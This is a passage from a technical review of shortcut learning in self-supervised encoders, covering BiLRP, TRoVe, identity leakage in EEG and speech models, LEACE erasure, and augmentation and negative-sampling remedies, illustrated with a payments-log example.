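All of these tests require someone to suspect a particular feature. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, look for unsuspected ones by tracing similarity scores back to the input. The effect takes its name from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Their starting point is a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output among the input features that produced it. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with similarity $\sum_k\Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$, the extended method, BiLRP, computes

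$$R_{ij}=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}_i\bigl(\Phi_k(x)\bigr)\,\mathrm{LRP}_j\bigl(\Phi_k(x')\bigr),$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the $k$-th number in the representation. $R_{ij}$ is the share of the similarity that comes from feature $i$ of one input together with feature $j$ of the other. On a payments log, a large value for the pair of account numbers would expose the shortcut.

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, an encoder trained contrastively to match medical images with captions. A classifier on top of it detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with a balanced accuracy of 88.6 percent. BiLRP traced the similarity between two positive scans to text printed on both. The scans came from two collections, only one of which contained positive scans. Within that collection, accuracy was 75.2 percent, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40 percent of the healthy scans. The training and test sets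 had no patients in common, but this had not exposed the problem.

Kauffmann and colleagues confirmed other findings by changing the test images. CLIP had relied on a logo to match pictures of garbage trucks, and its accuracy on eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent when every test image carried a logo. The accuracy of SimCLR and of Barlow Twins, a method without negatives, barely changed. On photographs of fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the people holding the fish. When the researchers kept only photographs with people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 percent for SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 percent for Barlow Twins. They attribute the reliance on people to random cropping, because a model can match two crops of a picture using only the person in its centre.

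BiLRP explains one pair of inputs at a time, and a person still has to judge whether the features it highlights are legitimate. Kauffmann and colleagues tested it only on images but expect it to extend to sequence models, for which LRP already exists.

### Searching for static features in video

*TRoVe* automates the search for models that process image sequences and text. It needs a trained model and a labelled validation set. First it turns every frame into a motionless clip by repeating it, encodes the clip, and clusters the results. A cluster might contain all the frames with trees. For each cluster $C$ and label $y$, it then adds two scores:

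$$\mathrm{ECS}=\mathrm{acc}^{y}_{\neg C}-\mathrm{acc}^{y}_{C},\qquad \mathrm{SBS}=\frac{1}{|C_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{I\in C_{\text{wrong}}}p\bigl(\hat y\mid I,I,\dots,I\bigr).$$

The error contribution score (ECS) is the model's accuracy on videos of class $y$ without a frame in the cluster, minus its accuracy on those with one. The static bias score (SBS) uses only frames from misclassified videos. It is the model's average confidence in the same wrong answer $\hat y$ when the input is just one of these frames, repeated. A high total means that errors are more common in videos with the feature and that a single static frame is enough to produce them.

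To check *TRoVe* against known answers, the researchers trained 101 contrastive models on clips of a moving circle. They planted a red background, a red rectangle or a red circle mainly in clips where the circle moved south. Of the 100 images that *TRoVe* ranked highest, between 97.8 and 100 percent contained the planted feature, depending on the feature. The closest competitor, which ranks frames by the model's confidence alone, reached between 57.9 and 95.6 percent. Overall, *TRoVe* improved on it by 28.6 percent. Using the static bias score without the error score reduced precision among the top ten images from 99.1 to 76.2 percent. The conditions were favourable because the researchers kept only models in which the planted feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points.

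They then examined six video models that recognise human actions and one model that classifies whether pneumonia is improving from successive X-rays. The video models had between 36 and 116 static biases each. VideoCLIP-XL was 15.4 points less accurate on "sticking tongue out" when a baby was in view, and often predicted "carrying baby" instead. Image models that average their frames had a mean of 134.5 biases, compared with 84.5 for the video models.

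The findings can also guide repairs. Learning new text prompts for videos containing the 20 worst features, without changing the models, raised one model's top-five accuracy on the most affected labels from 45.3 to 95.8 percent. Its top-five accuracy over all videos with these features rose from 73.4 to 77.7 percent.

*TRoVe* finds only static features that cause errors on the labelled task. If a background leads to the right answer throughout the validation set, the error score is low and the bias may go unnoticed. The features it finds also don't have to identify a particular entity, since features such as babies and trees appear in many videos.

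### Why entity-disjoint splits do not settle the question

If accuracy falls sharply on an entity-disjoint split, as it did for the traffic models, recognizing entities had inflated the original score. The effect is large in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes falls in accuracy from above 95 percent to about 60 percent.

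*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which earlier researchers had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.9047 for detecting chronic stress in recordings from 17 people. The same people appeared in the training and test sets, and the score was the best from four random splits, the worst of which gave 0.67. Fourteen of the 17 people had the same label in all their recordings, so recognising the person was nearly enough to predict the label. With an entity-disjoint split, Lin and colleagues obtained between 0.43 and 0.50 from three pretrained encoders, where guessing gives 0.50. They also used different training settings and averaged over runs, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

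A high score on an entity-disjoint split is still ambiguous. Suppose the patients in a study are older than the healthy volunteers, and age affects the brain's spectrum. An encoder that represents stable personal traits would then help classify new patients from the same study, even if it had learned nothing about the disease.

Labels that are fixed for each person make this problem worse. Li and colleagues distinguish them from labels that vary within a person, such as sleep stage or emotion, which a model cannot predict from identity alone. For a diagnosis such as dementia, no data split or recording schedule can provide examples of the same person with both labels. Lin and colleagues recommend checking results for such diagnoses against an independently established physiological marker.

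A low score is also inconclusive. In the stress data, a conventional classifier on hand-made features scored only 0.51, so the recordings may contain no usable sign of stress. An entity-disjoint split also cannot directly measure how much identity information an encoder represents, because a classifier cannot identify people who are absent from its training data. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), an audit of EEG encoders, therefore reports identification only where earlier recordings of the same people are available for comparison.

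### Erasing the entity direction

Another approach removes identity from the frozen representation and runs the other probes again. Lin and colleagues used LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. It replaces each representation $x$ with

$$x'=x-W^{-1}PW(x-\mu),\qquad W=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average representation and $\Sigma_{XX}$ the covariance matrix. $P$ projects onto the space spanned by $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, and $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between representations and entity labels. This gives every entity the same average representation while changing the vectors as little as possible. No linear classifier can then identify the entities in the data used to fit the eraser, though a nonlinear one may.

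If a dynamics probe improves after identity erasure, identity information had been interfering with it. If the probe's score does not change, the two kinds of information were already separable. If the score falls to chance, either the probe had been relying on identity or both kinds of information shared the same directions. Erasure cannot recover information the encoder did not represent, so a low score both before and after is consistent with a shortcut but does not prove one.

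In speech, Liu and colleagues erased the directions along which speakers' average representations differ most. On their largest contrastive encoder, the error in identifying 40 speakers rose from 0.5 to 82.3 percent, while the error on phones rose only from 25.2 to 25.4 percent. The directions partly transferred to new speakers, since erasing 57 directions estimated from 251 other people raised the speaker error to 65.5 percent. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) supports the claim that separation from speaker information makes phones easier to identify, but also finds that how evenly the phones spread over their own directions may matter more.

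The number of entities limits this test, because making the average representations of $k$ entities equal removes $k-1$ directions. With 10,000 accounts and a 256-dimensional representation, nothing would remain. An engineer could instead sample 100 accounts, which removes 99 directions, and compare the result with an erasure based on randomly reassigned account labels.

### The Identity Trap audit

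Lin and colleagues combined erasure with four other diagnostics to audit three EEG encoders, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE. All three were pretrained by masked modelling, so the audit is evidence about identity in pretrained representations, not about contrastive losses. The audit used four datasets, which differ in whether the label varies within a person and whether earlier research had established a marker that works across people.

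The first diagnostic measures how much of the variation between five-second windows lies between people:

$$f_{\text{person}}=\frac{\sum_{c} n_c\,\lVert\bar z_c-\bar z\rVert^{2}}{\sum_i\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^{2}},$$

where $z_i$ is the representation of a window, $\bar z$ the overall average, and $\bar z_c$ the average over person $c$'s $n_c$ windows. Random vectors would give about $(S-1)/(N-1)$ for $S$ people and $N$ windows. The table gives the range over the three encoders. Label accuracy is for a linear probe on the frozen encoder with an entity-disjoint split.

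| Dataset | Label varies within a person | Established marker | Variation between people, frozen | Random vectors | After fine-tuning | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Yes | Yes | 27–30% | 2.0% | 45–60% | 71–76% |
| Alzheimer's disease | No | Yes | 46–59% | 0.7% | 79–82% | 75–81% |
| Sleep deprivation | Yes | No | 31–39% | 0.8% | 49–51% | 54–56% |
| Chronic stress | Rarely | No | 18–21% | 0.3% | 53–81% | 44–50% |

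In all 12 combinations of encoder and dataset, variation between people was 13 to 89 times as high as for random vectors. These multiples are not comparable between datasets, because the value for random vectors shrinks as the number of windows grows. For example, the stress dataset has a higher multiple than the mental arithmetic dataset, although a smaller share of its variation lies between people. The Alzheimer's dataset has only one recording per person, so its variation between people includes anything specific to that session, such as electrode placement.

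Fine-tuning on the labels increased the share between people every time, by 10 to 63 points. The share associated with the label rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points on the two datasets with an established marker, and changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points on the other two. Fine-tuning the whole encoder was more accurate than the frozen probe in only 3 of the 12 combinations.

A linear probe identified people with 59 to 99.5 percent accuracy before erasure and at most 5.3 percent afterwards. On mental arithmetic, erasure raised label accuracy by 12.0 points for LaBraM, 6.0 for CBraMod and 7.4 for REVE. This brought LaBraM to 87.5 percent, above the 84.7 percent of a conventional classifier using hand-made features. Accuracy rose by 4 to 27 points on three further datasets with established markers, but on two datasets without such markers the changes ranged from a loss of 18.4 points to a gain of 4.6.

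These gains may be optimistic. The eraser removed one fewer direction than the total number of people, which suggests that Lin and colleagues fitted it to everyone, including those in the test set. If so, it centred each test person's recordings across both rest and arithmetic, and doing the same for a new person would require recordings in both states. The identity scores after erasure support this reading. Several were 0.0 percent, below the 2.8 percent expected from guessing among 36 people, which can happen when the eraser has been fitted to the test windows.

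Linear erasure also did not remove all identity information. A small nonlinear network still recognised people from REVE's representations with 56.4 percent accuracy on the sleep data and 40.0 percent on the stress data. For LaBraM and CBraMod, its accuracy never exceeded 7 percent.

Lin and colleagues edited EEG recordings to find out which part of the signal carries identity. An EEG spectrum combines a smooth background, whose power falls as frequency rises, with peaks at particular rhythms. The background (the aperiodic or 1/f component) differs between people and stays fairly stable over time. Removing it lowered the accuracy of identifying people by 9 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod on all four datasets, while removing the peaks changed it by at most 0.4 points. The background therefore carries identity, but so do other parts of the signal, since LaBraM still identified people in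 the arithmetic data with about 69 percent accuracy without it. REVE's scores hardly changed, and its design differs from the other models' in too many ways to say why.

The fourth diagnostic applies the probes at successive depths of the encoder. Identity became easy to read within the first two or three blocks. On the stress data, label accuracy started at 47 to 49 percent, already below chance, and declined with depth. Lin and colleagues interpret the decline as the loss of a modest signal, but there may have been no signal at the start.

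The last diagnostic compares how each person's representation changes between two states. The average cosine similarity between different people's changes was 0.07 to 0.15 for mental arithmetic and about zero for sleep deprivation. Each person's recordings differed after a night without sleep, but the changes had no common direction, so little of what a classifier learned from some people applied to others.

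### An order of tests for the payments log

An engineer with an encoder trained on the payments log could run the tests in this order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Train a supervised fraud model on ordered and on shuffled events, moving the timestamps too. If order and timing make no difference, the labels cannot reveal whether the encoder has missed them, and the later steps need a planted pattern.
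2. Train a matching model on only the account number and city code of both windows. A high score means that the shortcut is available.
3. Compare the encoder's matching accuracy among windows from different accounts with its accuracy among windows from the same account. High accuracy on the first and chance on the second is the clearest sign of the shortcut.
4. Fit the identity and dynamics probes, with an untrained encoder for comparison.
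5. Swap account numbers and city codes between similar accounts to see whether the encoder relies on these fields or on habits.
6. Erase identity for a sample of accounts and repeat the dynamics probe.
7. Test fraud detection on new accounts, each with equal numbers of fraudulent and ordinary windows.
8. Pretrain again without the suspected fields. If the dynamics probe then improves, the identifier had been keeping the encoder from learning the dynamics.

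## Removing or disguising the identifying features

When tests trace a weak representation to an identifier, the most direct remedy is to stop the encoder from using it. An engineer can delete the identifier from the input, randomise it separately in each window, or subtract it from the representation after encoding, and each method removes a different condition that the shortcut depends on.

### Three operations on the payments log

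Deleting the account number works because the encoder can match two windows by that number only if it appears in both. But the number must be deleted from every window. If it is masked in a random half of all windows, the number alone can still lower the loss from 5.55 to about 4.0 nats with 256 candidates.

Randomisation stops the identifier from staying constant across windows. The engineer replaces each account number with a random one, drawn afresh for every window, so that the anchor and its positive no longer share a number. If both windows from account 4417 received the same new number, the encoder could still match them by it. Within a single window, however, the replacement should be consistent. For example, if a customer switches to a new card after a refusal, giving each card its own random code for that window hides which cards they were but preserves the switch, which deleting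 the card numbers would lose.

Normalisation acts on the finished representation, for example by subtracting each account's average vector so that accounts no longer differ on average. Like linear erasure, this cannot recover dynamics that the encoder never learned. If the encoder copied only the account number, subtracting the average leaves a vector of zeros.

### What augmentation keeps and what it discards

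Deleting or randomising part of the input is a form of augmentation, and von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out when augmentation has the intended effect. They assume that hidden variables generate each observation $x$. The two members of a positive pair share some of these variables exactly, which they call content, while the others, called style, may change. The encoder $g$ has as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

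$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^{2}-H\bigl(g(x)\bigr),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the other member of the pair and $H$ is the entropy of the output. As in the limit of InfoNCE with many negatives, the first term pulls the pair together and the second spreads the outputs out. The theorem says that every encoder with the lowest loss represents all of the content and none of the style.

The proof starts from an encoder that reads only the content and spreads it evenly over the available range. This encoder makes the first term zero and the entropy as high as possible, so any other encoder with the lowest loss must do the same. If such an encoder's output depended on style, some changes of style would give the members of a pair different outputs, and the first term would be above zero. A smooth function that spreads the content evenly over the same number of dimensions must be invertible,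 so the output loses no content.

An account number left unchanged in both windows counts as content under this definition, and the ideal encoder keeps it. Randomising the number turns it into style. The theorem requires every style variable to have some chance of changing, so randomising only the last two digits would leave the other digits as content.

Under the same definition, whatever changes between two windows from different times is also style, so the ideal encoder discards a burst of purchases that appears in only one window of account 9051. Removing the identifier therefore does not ensure that the encoder learns temporal dynamics instead. The theorem does not cover designs in which a second network predicts the later window from the earlier one.

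What the encoder learns also depends on the size of its representation. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, an encoder with too few outputs learned only a mixture of the content, and one with too many used the spare outputs for style, because this raised the entropy. In the main simulations, with five content and five style variables, a nonlinear probe recovered the content almost perfectly. It explained 7 percent of the variance in style when style was independent of content, but 80 percent when style depended on content. Similarly, after an engineer randomises account numbers, a probe may still identify accounts from their spending habits.

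Tests on rendered images of seven kinds of object show how far results can depart from the theorem in practice. The table gives probe scores after contrastive training with different augmentations. Guessing would score 0.14 for object class.

| What changes between the two views | Object class | Background hue |
|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Colours | 0.42 | 0.01 |
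| Small crops and colours | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Large crops and colours | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The object's class is the same in both views in every row, so it should count as content. Yet with small crops alone, the encoder learned the background hue perfectly and the class not at all. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute such failures to shortcuts. They note that the theorem assumes continuous variables, whereas class is discrete, and that the theorem describes the best possible encoder, which training may not reach.

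### Colour fringes in photographs

An early case of this problem involved still photographs and a non-contrastive pretext task. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to classify the relative position of two neighbouring patches of a photograph into one of eight arrangements. They expected the network to need knowledge of objects, such as where a cat's ear lies relative to its eye. To stop the network from following lines and textures across the border, they left a gap of about half a patch between the patches and shifted each one by a few random pixels.

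The network still used another shortcut. When the researchers looked up which patches it represented as similar, some matches came from the same place in their photographs regardless of what they showed. The cause was the camera lens, which bends colours by slightly different amounts. In some cameras, the green part of the image is a little smaller than the rest, which leaves green and magenta fringes that vary with distance from the centre. A network can use these fringes to work out where each patch was without knowing anything about objects. The fringes reveal position rather than an entity, but they provide a shortcut in the same way as an identifier.

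Doersch and colleagues tried two remedies. One removed the green–magenta component from every pixel. The other replaced two of the three colour channels in each patch, chosen at random, with faint noise. To measure the effect of the first, they trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the colour component raised the error to 0.321, so the network kept about 43 percent of its advantage over guessing the centre.

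Deleting two colour channels did no visible harm. After fine-tuning for object detection, the network scored 46.3 with the channels deleted and 45.7 with the milder remedy, compared with 39.8 without pretraining. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) later proposed blurring the colour information but not the brightness, which obscures the fringes and keeps some of the colour pattern.

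### Changing the background of a video

In video, the corresponding step is to disguise the background. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Removing the Background by Adding the Background*, took two differently cropped copies of a clip as the positive pair. In one copy, they blended a single frame $x^{(k)}$ into every frame $x^{(j)}$:

$$\hat x^{(j)}=(1-\lambda)\,x^{(j)}+\lambda\,x^{(k)},$$

with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 0.3. The blend weakens changes over time by a factor of $1-\lambda$ but otherwise preserves them.

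*Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the background instead. The method subtracts neighbouring frames to find the edges of moving objects and uses colour to estimate the rest of each object. It keeps the half of the image most likely to be foreground and fills the other half from another video. The table shows accuracy after contrastive pretraining on UCF101 and fine-tuning on two sets of action videos.

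| Change to one of the two clips | UCF101 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|
| **Blending** | | |
| None | 72.7% | 42.1% |
| Frame from another video | 77.4% | 46.5% |
| Frame from the same video | 82.4% | 52.9% |
| Another moving video | 68.3% | 38.1% |
| **Replacing the background** | | |
| None | 75.8% | 45.5% |
| Background from the same video | 77.4% | 47.6% |
| Background from another video | 81.2% | 52.6% |

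The two studies disagree about the best source of the added material. This is probably because blending covers the whole image, so a frame from another video also obscures the moving figure, whereas replacement leaves most of the figure intact.

The replacement results fit the identity argument well, since a background from the same video still identifies that video. The blending results are harder to explain. Where nothing moves, $x^{(j)}$ and $x^{(k)}$ are equal and the formula returns the original pixel, so blending in a frame from the same video leaves a fixed background unchanged. It does add a faint, static copy of whatever was moving, and the encoder may benefit from learning to ignore this copy. If the camera moves, blending changes the background as well.

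Wang and colleagues have good evidence that the gain does not depend on backgrounds in the test videos. They pretrained on a larger collection, then fine-tuned and tested on HMDB51 clips cropped to the actors. Blending improved accuracy by 16.1 points on the cropped clips, compared with 18.2 on the full clips. Blending helped less with pretext tasks that do not match clips. For the same type of network pretrained on UCF101, it added 11.9 points to contrastive training but only 2.9 to predicting clip order and 3.1 to solving a space-time puzzle. Part of the larger gain may come from the extra negatives the contrastive version took from the anchor's own video.

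Replacement can also introduce a new shortcut. Ding and colleagues warn that if they filled the background with still images, the model could learn just to tell moving regions from still ones. Their method for finding the foreground is unreliable when the camera moves or when figure and background have similar colours. A simpler version, which divided the frame into a 4-by-4 grid and kept the eight squares with the most movement, matched the full method when pretraining and testing both used UCF101. After pretraining on the larger collection, it scored about two points lower than the full method on both tests. They suspect that the simpler version left some background in place, which had helped on familiar scenes.

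A simpler way to delete a fixed background is to subtract each frame from the next. In their later work on dual contrastive learning, Ding and colleagues matched clips to these frame differences. A linear probe on UCF101 then scored 55.2 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for matching ordinary clips. Matching each clip to both a still frame and a difference raised the score to 60.2 percent, but this required taking both from another moment in the video. When they came from the anchor's own clip, the score fell to 41.7 percent, which the researchers attribute to low-level information shared by the inputs. The 2026 MotionJEPA world model uses the same subtraction without negatives.

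### Moving patches and jittered frames

In *Tubelet-Contrastive Self-Supervision for Video-Efficient Generalization*, Thoker, Doughty and Snoek (2023) went further and made positive pairs from two different videos. They cut small patches from one video and pasted them onto both, moving them along the same random paths. The two backgrounds have nothing in common, so the model cannot use them to match the pair. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled clips, with the usual pairs from one video in the first row.

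| What the positive pair shares | UCF101 | Gymnastics |
|---|---|---|
| Source video | 57.5% | 29.5% |
| Pasted patches that stay still | 48.2% | 28.2% |
| Patches that move | 63.0% | 45.6% |
| Patches that move and rotate | 65.5% | 48.0% |

Still patches did worse than no patches, as expected from the identity argument, because they replace one static identifier with another that carries no information about the scene. Thoker and colleagues argue that the moving patches force the network to rely on motion. This does not quite follow, because both videos contain the same patches and an encoder could still match them by appearance. The gains show that motion made the task more useful, but not that it eliminated the shortcut.

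With the encoder frozen, the method raised accuracy on gymnastics from 19.7 to 34.1 percent but lowered it from 58.9 to 30.0 percent on UCF101, where the setting often reveals the action. Fine-tuning on all the labels raised UCF101 accuracy to 91.0 percent, compared with 87.1 percent for ordinary pairs. Someone who has few labels or needs to keep the encoder frozen would not get this benefit. Even after pretraining on the full collection, the method reached only 65.7 percent on UCF101 with 1,000 labels, while a competing method that also learned from sound reached 78.4 percent.

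VideoMAE, which is pretrained by masked prediction, scored higher on Something-Something-v2 than the encoder pretrained with moving patches (69.7 against 60.2 percent), but much lower at telling apart eleven kinds of gymnastic jump (37.0 against 80.1 percent). The two encoders also differ in design and size.

Applying the same augmentation to every frame of a clip can also leave a shortcut. In *No More Shortcuts*, Dave, Jenni and Shah (2024) combined a contrastive loss with two tasks about time. The model had to find frames that were out of order and estimate how many frames had been skipped. They then trained a model that saw only a small patch of each frame. It scored 78.2 on the first task, compared with 87.6 for a model that saw whole frames, so comparing tiny details between frames was nearly enough to do the task.

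They cropped and resized every frame independently. The patch model's score fell to 26.1, while the full model still reached 84.1. Training with this change raised a linear probe's accuracy on HMDB51 from 55.6 to 58.7 percent. The shortcut here was local similarity, not identity, but the remedy relies on the same principle as giving each window its own random account number. Most of the improvement on UCF101 came from the two tasks about time. Further contrastive training on video raised a linear probe's accuracy only from 85.1 to 85.3 percent, while adding both tasks raised it to 89.9 percent.

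### Removing the speaker after training

Speech researchers have more often removed the identifier from the finished representation. In *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021) reasoned that an utterance's average vector should mainly reflect the speaker, because the speaker stays the same while the sounds change. They confirmed this for a large contrastive encoder by comparing average vectors to assign new utterances to one of 40 speakers. This was 95.8 percent accurate, close to the 98.8 percent of a system trained to recognise speakers.

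The remedy subtracts the utterance's average from every vector and scales each coordinate to a variance of one. The table shows how well probes then identified speakers and phones.

| Probe | Speaker, before | Speaker, after | Phone, before | Phone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93.4% | 14.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Nonlinear | 99.5% | 89.0% | 80.1% | 79.7% |

After the operation, a linear classifier could no longer identify the speaker, but the information remained. Equalising averages and variances leaves other differences between speakers, such as how the coordinates vary together, and a nonlinear network can use these.

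Replacing each vector with the nearest of 50 cluster centres removed much more speaker information. Speaker accuracy fell to 3.4 percent, close to the 2.5 percent expected from guessing, but phone accuracy also fell, to 46.6 percent. Normalising the vectors before clustering produced better units. A language model trained on them distinguished real spoken words from invented ones 65 percent of the time, up from 61 percent without normalising. Its accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences rose only from 53 to 54 percent (guessing gives 50), so removing speaker information barely helped with sentence structure.

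Liu and colleagues examined why speaker information is so easy to separate from phones. They averaged the same encoder's vectors by speaker and by phone, and found the directions along which each set of averages varied most. The 20 main speaker directions were nearly perpendicular to the phone directions, with an average cosine of 0.13 to the closest one. Unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space would give about 0.1, so the result can be explained without a mechanism that pushes the two kinds of information apart. The separation was incomplete, because two of the leading directions in the combined data distinguished male from female voices and also carried phonetic information.

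The erasure of speaker directions described earlier relies on this separation. For a direction $v$ of length one, Liu and colleagues replaced each vector $z$ with

$$z'=z-(z^{\top}v)\,v.$$

Removing fixed directions usually helped phone recognition more than subtracting each utterance's average did. For a smaller contrastive encoder tested on new speakers, the error rate in matching sounds across speakers fell from 7.48 to 6.37 percent with the directions removed, and to 6.91 percent with the average subtracted. Subtracting the average worked slightly better for APC, an encoder trained to predict future frames without a contrastive loss. Removing fixed directions is also more practical for live speech, because the engineer can compute them in advance from other speakers instead of waiting for an utterance to end.

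The contrastive encoders suited the method because training with negatives drawn only from the anchor's own speaker had taught them to represent phones well. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether normalisation could fix an encoder that relied on identity during training.

### Disguising habits

Deleting the account number and randomising the city code in the payments log would still leave each customer's habits, such as the morning coffee on account 4417. An encoder could rely on these habits instead, as the traffic models did on their remaining header fields. Habits are harder to remove than header fields because they consist of the same events as the temporal dynamics.

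An engineer could disguise some identifying features by shifting all the times in a window by the same random interval and multiplying all the payments by the same random factor, with a new interval and factor for each window. The encoder could then no longer match accounts by their usual hour or usual spending. The gaps between purchases and the relative sizes of payments would stay the same, so the two purchases on account 9051 would still be two minutes apart, and the first would still cost about twice as much as the second.

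But the encoder would also lose the fact that they happened after eleven at night and came to more than a thousand in total, both of which may be useful evidence of fraud. Von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise note that style in general may correlate with the task even when the designer wants the encoder to ignore it. The engineer could pass the original times and amounts to the fraud classifier alongside the representation, but the classifier would then have to learn from its few labels how they relate to the sequence of events.

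Shifting and scaling would not hide the customer's preference for cafés over fuel stations. Randomising the merchant categories would hide it but also destroy much of the sequence that the encoder is supposed to learn. The engineer also has to know about a habit before disguising it. Doersch and colleagues noticed the colour fringes only because they inspected the network's matches, and a pattern in payment times or amounts would be harder to spot by eye.

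## Drawing negatives from the same entity

An engineer who wants to disguise a customer's habits in the input must first identify them. Drawing negatives from the same account avoids that step, because the engineer only needs to know which windows came from the same account. If every negative for a window from account 4417 is another window from that account, all the candidates share the account number, the home city and the habit of buying coffee in the morning, so none of these can distinguish the positive from the negatives.

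### The effect on the payments log

In the earlier example, each anchor had 256 candidates, and an encoder that read only the account number reduced the loss from 5.55 to 0.018 nats. The table shows how that encoder's loss changes when some of the 255 negatives come from the anchor's own account and the rest from random accounts.

| Negatives taken from the anchor's account | Loss the account number can remove (nats) | Loss left for temporal dynamics (nats) |
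|---|---|---|
| None on purpose | 5.53 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4.84 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 255 | 0 | 5.55 |

Adding a single negative from the same account has a large effect because two candidates then share the anchor's account number. An encoder that uses only the account number can't tell them apart, so it gives the positive a probability of about one half. Without the added negative, such ties occur for only 2.5 percent of anchors. The average of $1-P^{+}$, which sets the size of the gradient, rises from 0.0126 to about 0.50, a 40-fold increase.

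The account number removes most of the loss in the second row, so an encoder trained this way can lower its loss by representing both identity and dynamics. The account number becomes useless only in the last row. The right-hand column is an upper limit, because a customer's next purchases may not be predictable enough to identify the true continuation.

### Five sources of negatives in speech

Van den Oord and colleagues compared five sources of negatives in their 2018 speech experiment. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe for phones after training with each source.

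| Source of the negatives | Anchor's own recording included | Anchor's own recording left out |
|---|---|---|
| Several speakers | 64.6% | 57.3% |
| The anchor's speaker | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| The anchor's recording only | 65.2% | – |

In the middle column, switching from several speakers to one gained only 0.9 points, but this may understate how much the voice matters, because both runs included negatives from the anchor's own recording, which no encoder can reject by voice. The negatives came from batches of eight stretches of speech, so with even sampling about one in eight would have come from the anchor's own stretch. By the arithmetic above, a much smaller share would already reward the encoder for learning the sounds.

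The right-hand column is more informative because it leaves out negatives from the anchor's recording. With several speakers, this let the encoder reject nearly every negative by voice, and phone accuracy fell by 7.3 points. With one speaker, it fell by only 0.9 points. The larger drop therefore came mainly from letting the encoder use the voice, or something that goes with it such as the speaker's microphone, to reject negatives, rather than from losing negatives from the same recording.

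Even the worst encoder did far better than an untrained one, which scored 27.6 percent, so speaker information had only partly displaced phonetic information. Van den Oord and colleagues give one figure per setting, and differences of less than a percentage point may be due to chance. They report speaker accuracy only for the default negatives, so the comparison does not show how much speaker information the other representations contain.

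### Later speech experiments

*An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning* (Chung, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) explains the effect through the density ratio, where speaker information cancels out if the negatives come from the anchor's own utterance, as in the earlier derivation.

Drawing the nine negatives for each target from the same utterance instead of the whole batch lowered the phone error rate from 51.3 to 47.5 percent when the target was two steps ahead. For targets 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead, the gain was between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points. Chung and colleagues had already normalised the audio for each speaker, which probably removed some of the cues to the speaker's voice and may explain why the gains were small.

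Van Niekerk, Nortje and Kamper (2020) found a much larger effect in *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge*. Their encoder replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned codes, and they took the negatives from other utterances, either by the same speaker or by a mix of speakers. This closely matches the right-hand column of the 2018 comparison. The table gives the accuracy of a nonlinear speaker probe and the error rate on the ABX test, in which a second person speaks the matching recording. Guessing would give an ABX error of 50 percent.

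| Representation | Negatives | Speaker accuracy | ABX error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | Mix of speakers | 80.3% | 36.2% |
| Codes | Same speaker | 47.4% | 13.4% |
| Vectors, trained without codes | Same speaker | 99.7% | 16.4% |
| Spectrogram (no training) | – | 98.9% | 27.0% |

With negatives from a mix of speakers, the codes were worse for telling sounds apart than the encoder's input spectrogram. A limited set of codes worsens the competition between voice and sound, because each code used to distinguish speakers can't be used to distinguish sounds.

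The third row shows that same-speaker negatives do not remove the voice by themselves. Training no longer rewards the encoder for representing identity, but does not penalise it either. Identity may remain useful, since the best score with same-entity negatives, $p(f^{+}\mid f,c)/p(f^{+}\mid c)$, still depends on the context $c$. For example, knowing how a person pronounces vowels helps to predict their next sound. The theorem that an encoder suppresses features shared by the negatives assumes unlimited negatives, whereas van Niekerk and colleagues used 17 per step.

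Phone tests concern single sounds or groups of three. In *Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning*, Bhati, Villalba and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model finds where one phone or word ends and the next begins, which is closer to temporal dynamics. Their model marks a word boundary where the next segment is hard to predict from the previous ones. The table gives the R-value, a score that is 100 for perfect boundaries, averaged over three runs.

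| Negatives | TIMIT, phones | TIMIT, words | Buckeye, phones | Buckeye, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed utterances | 86.3 | 37.4 | 72.0 | 41.2 |
| Same utterance | 86.7 | 40.0 | 80.2 | 44.5 |

Same-utterance negatives did better in all four columns, though the gain for phones on TIMIT was under half a point.

### Choosing what the negatives share

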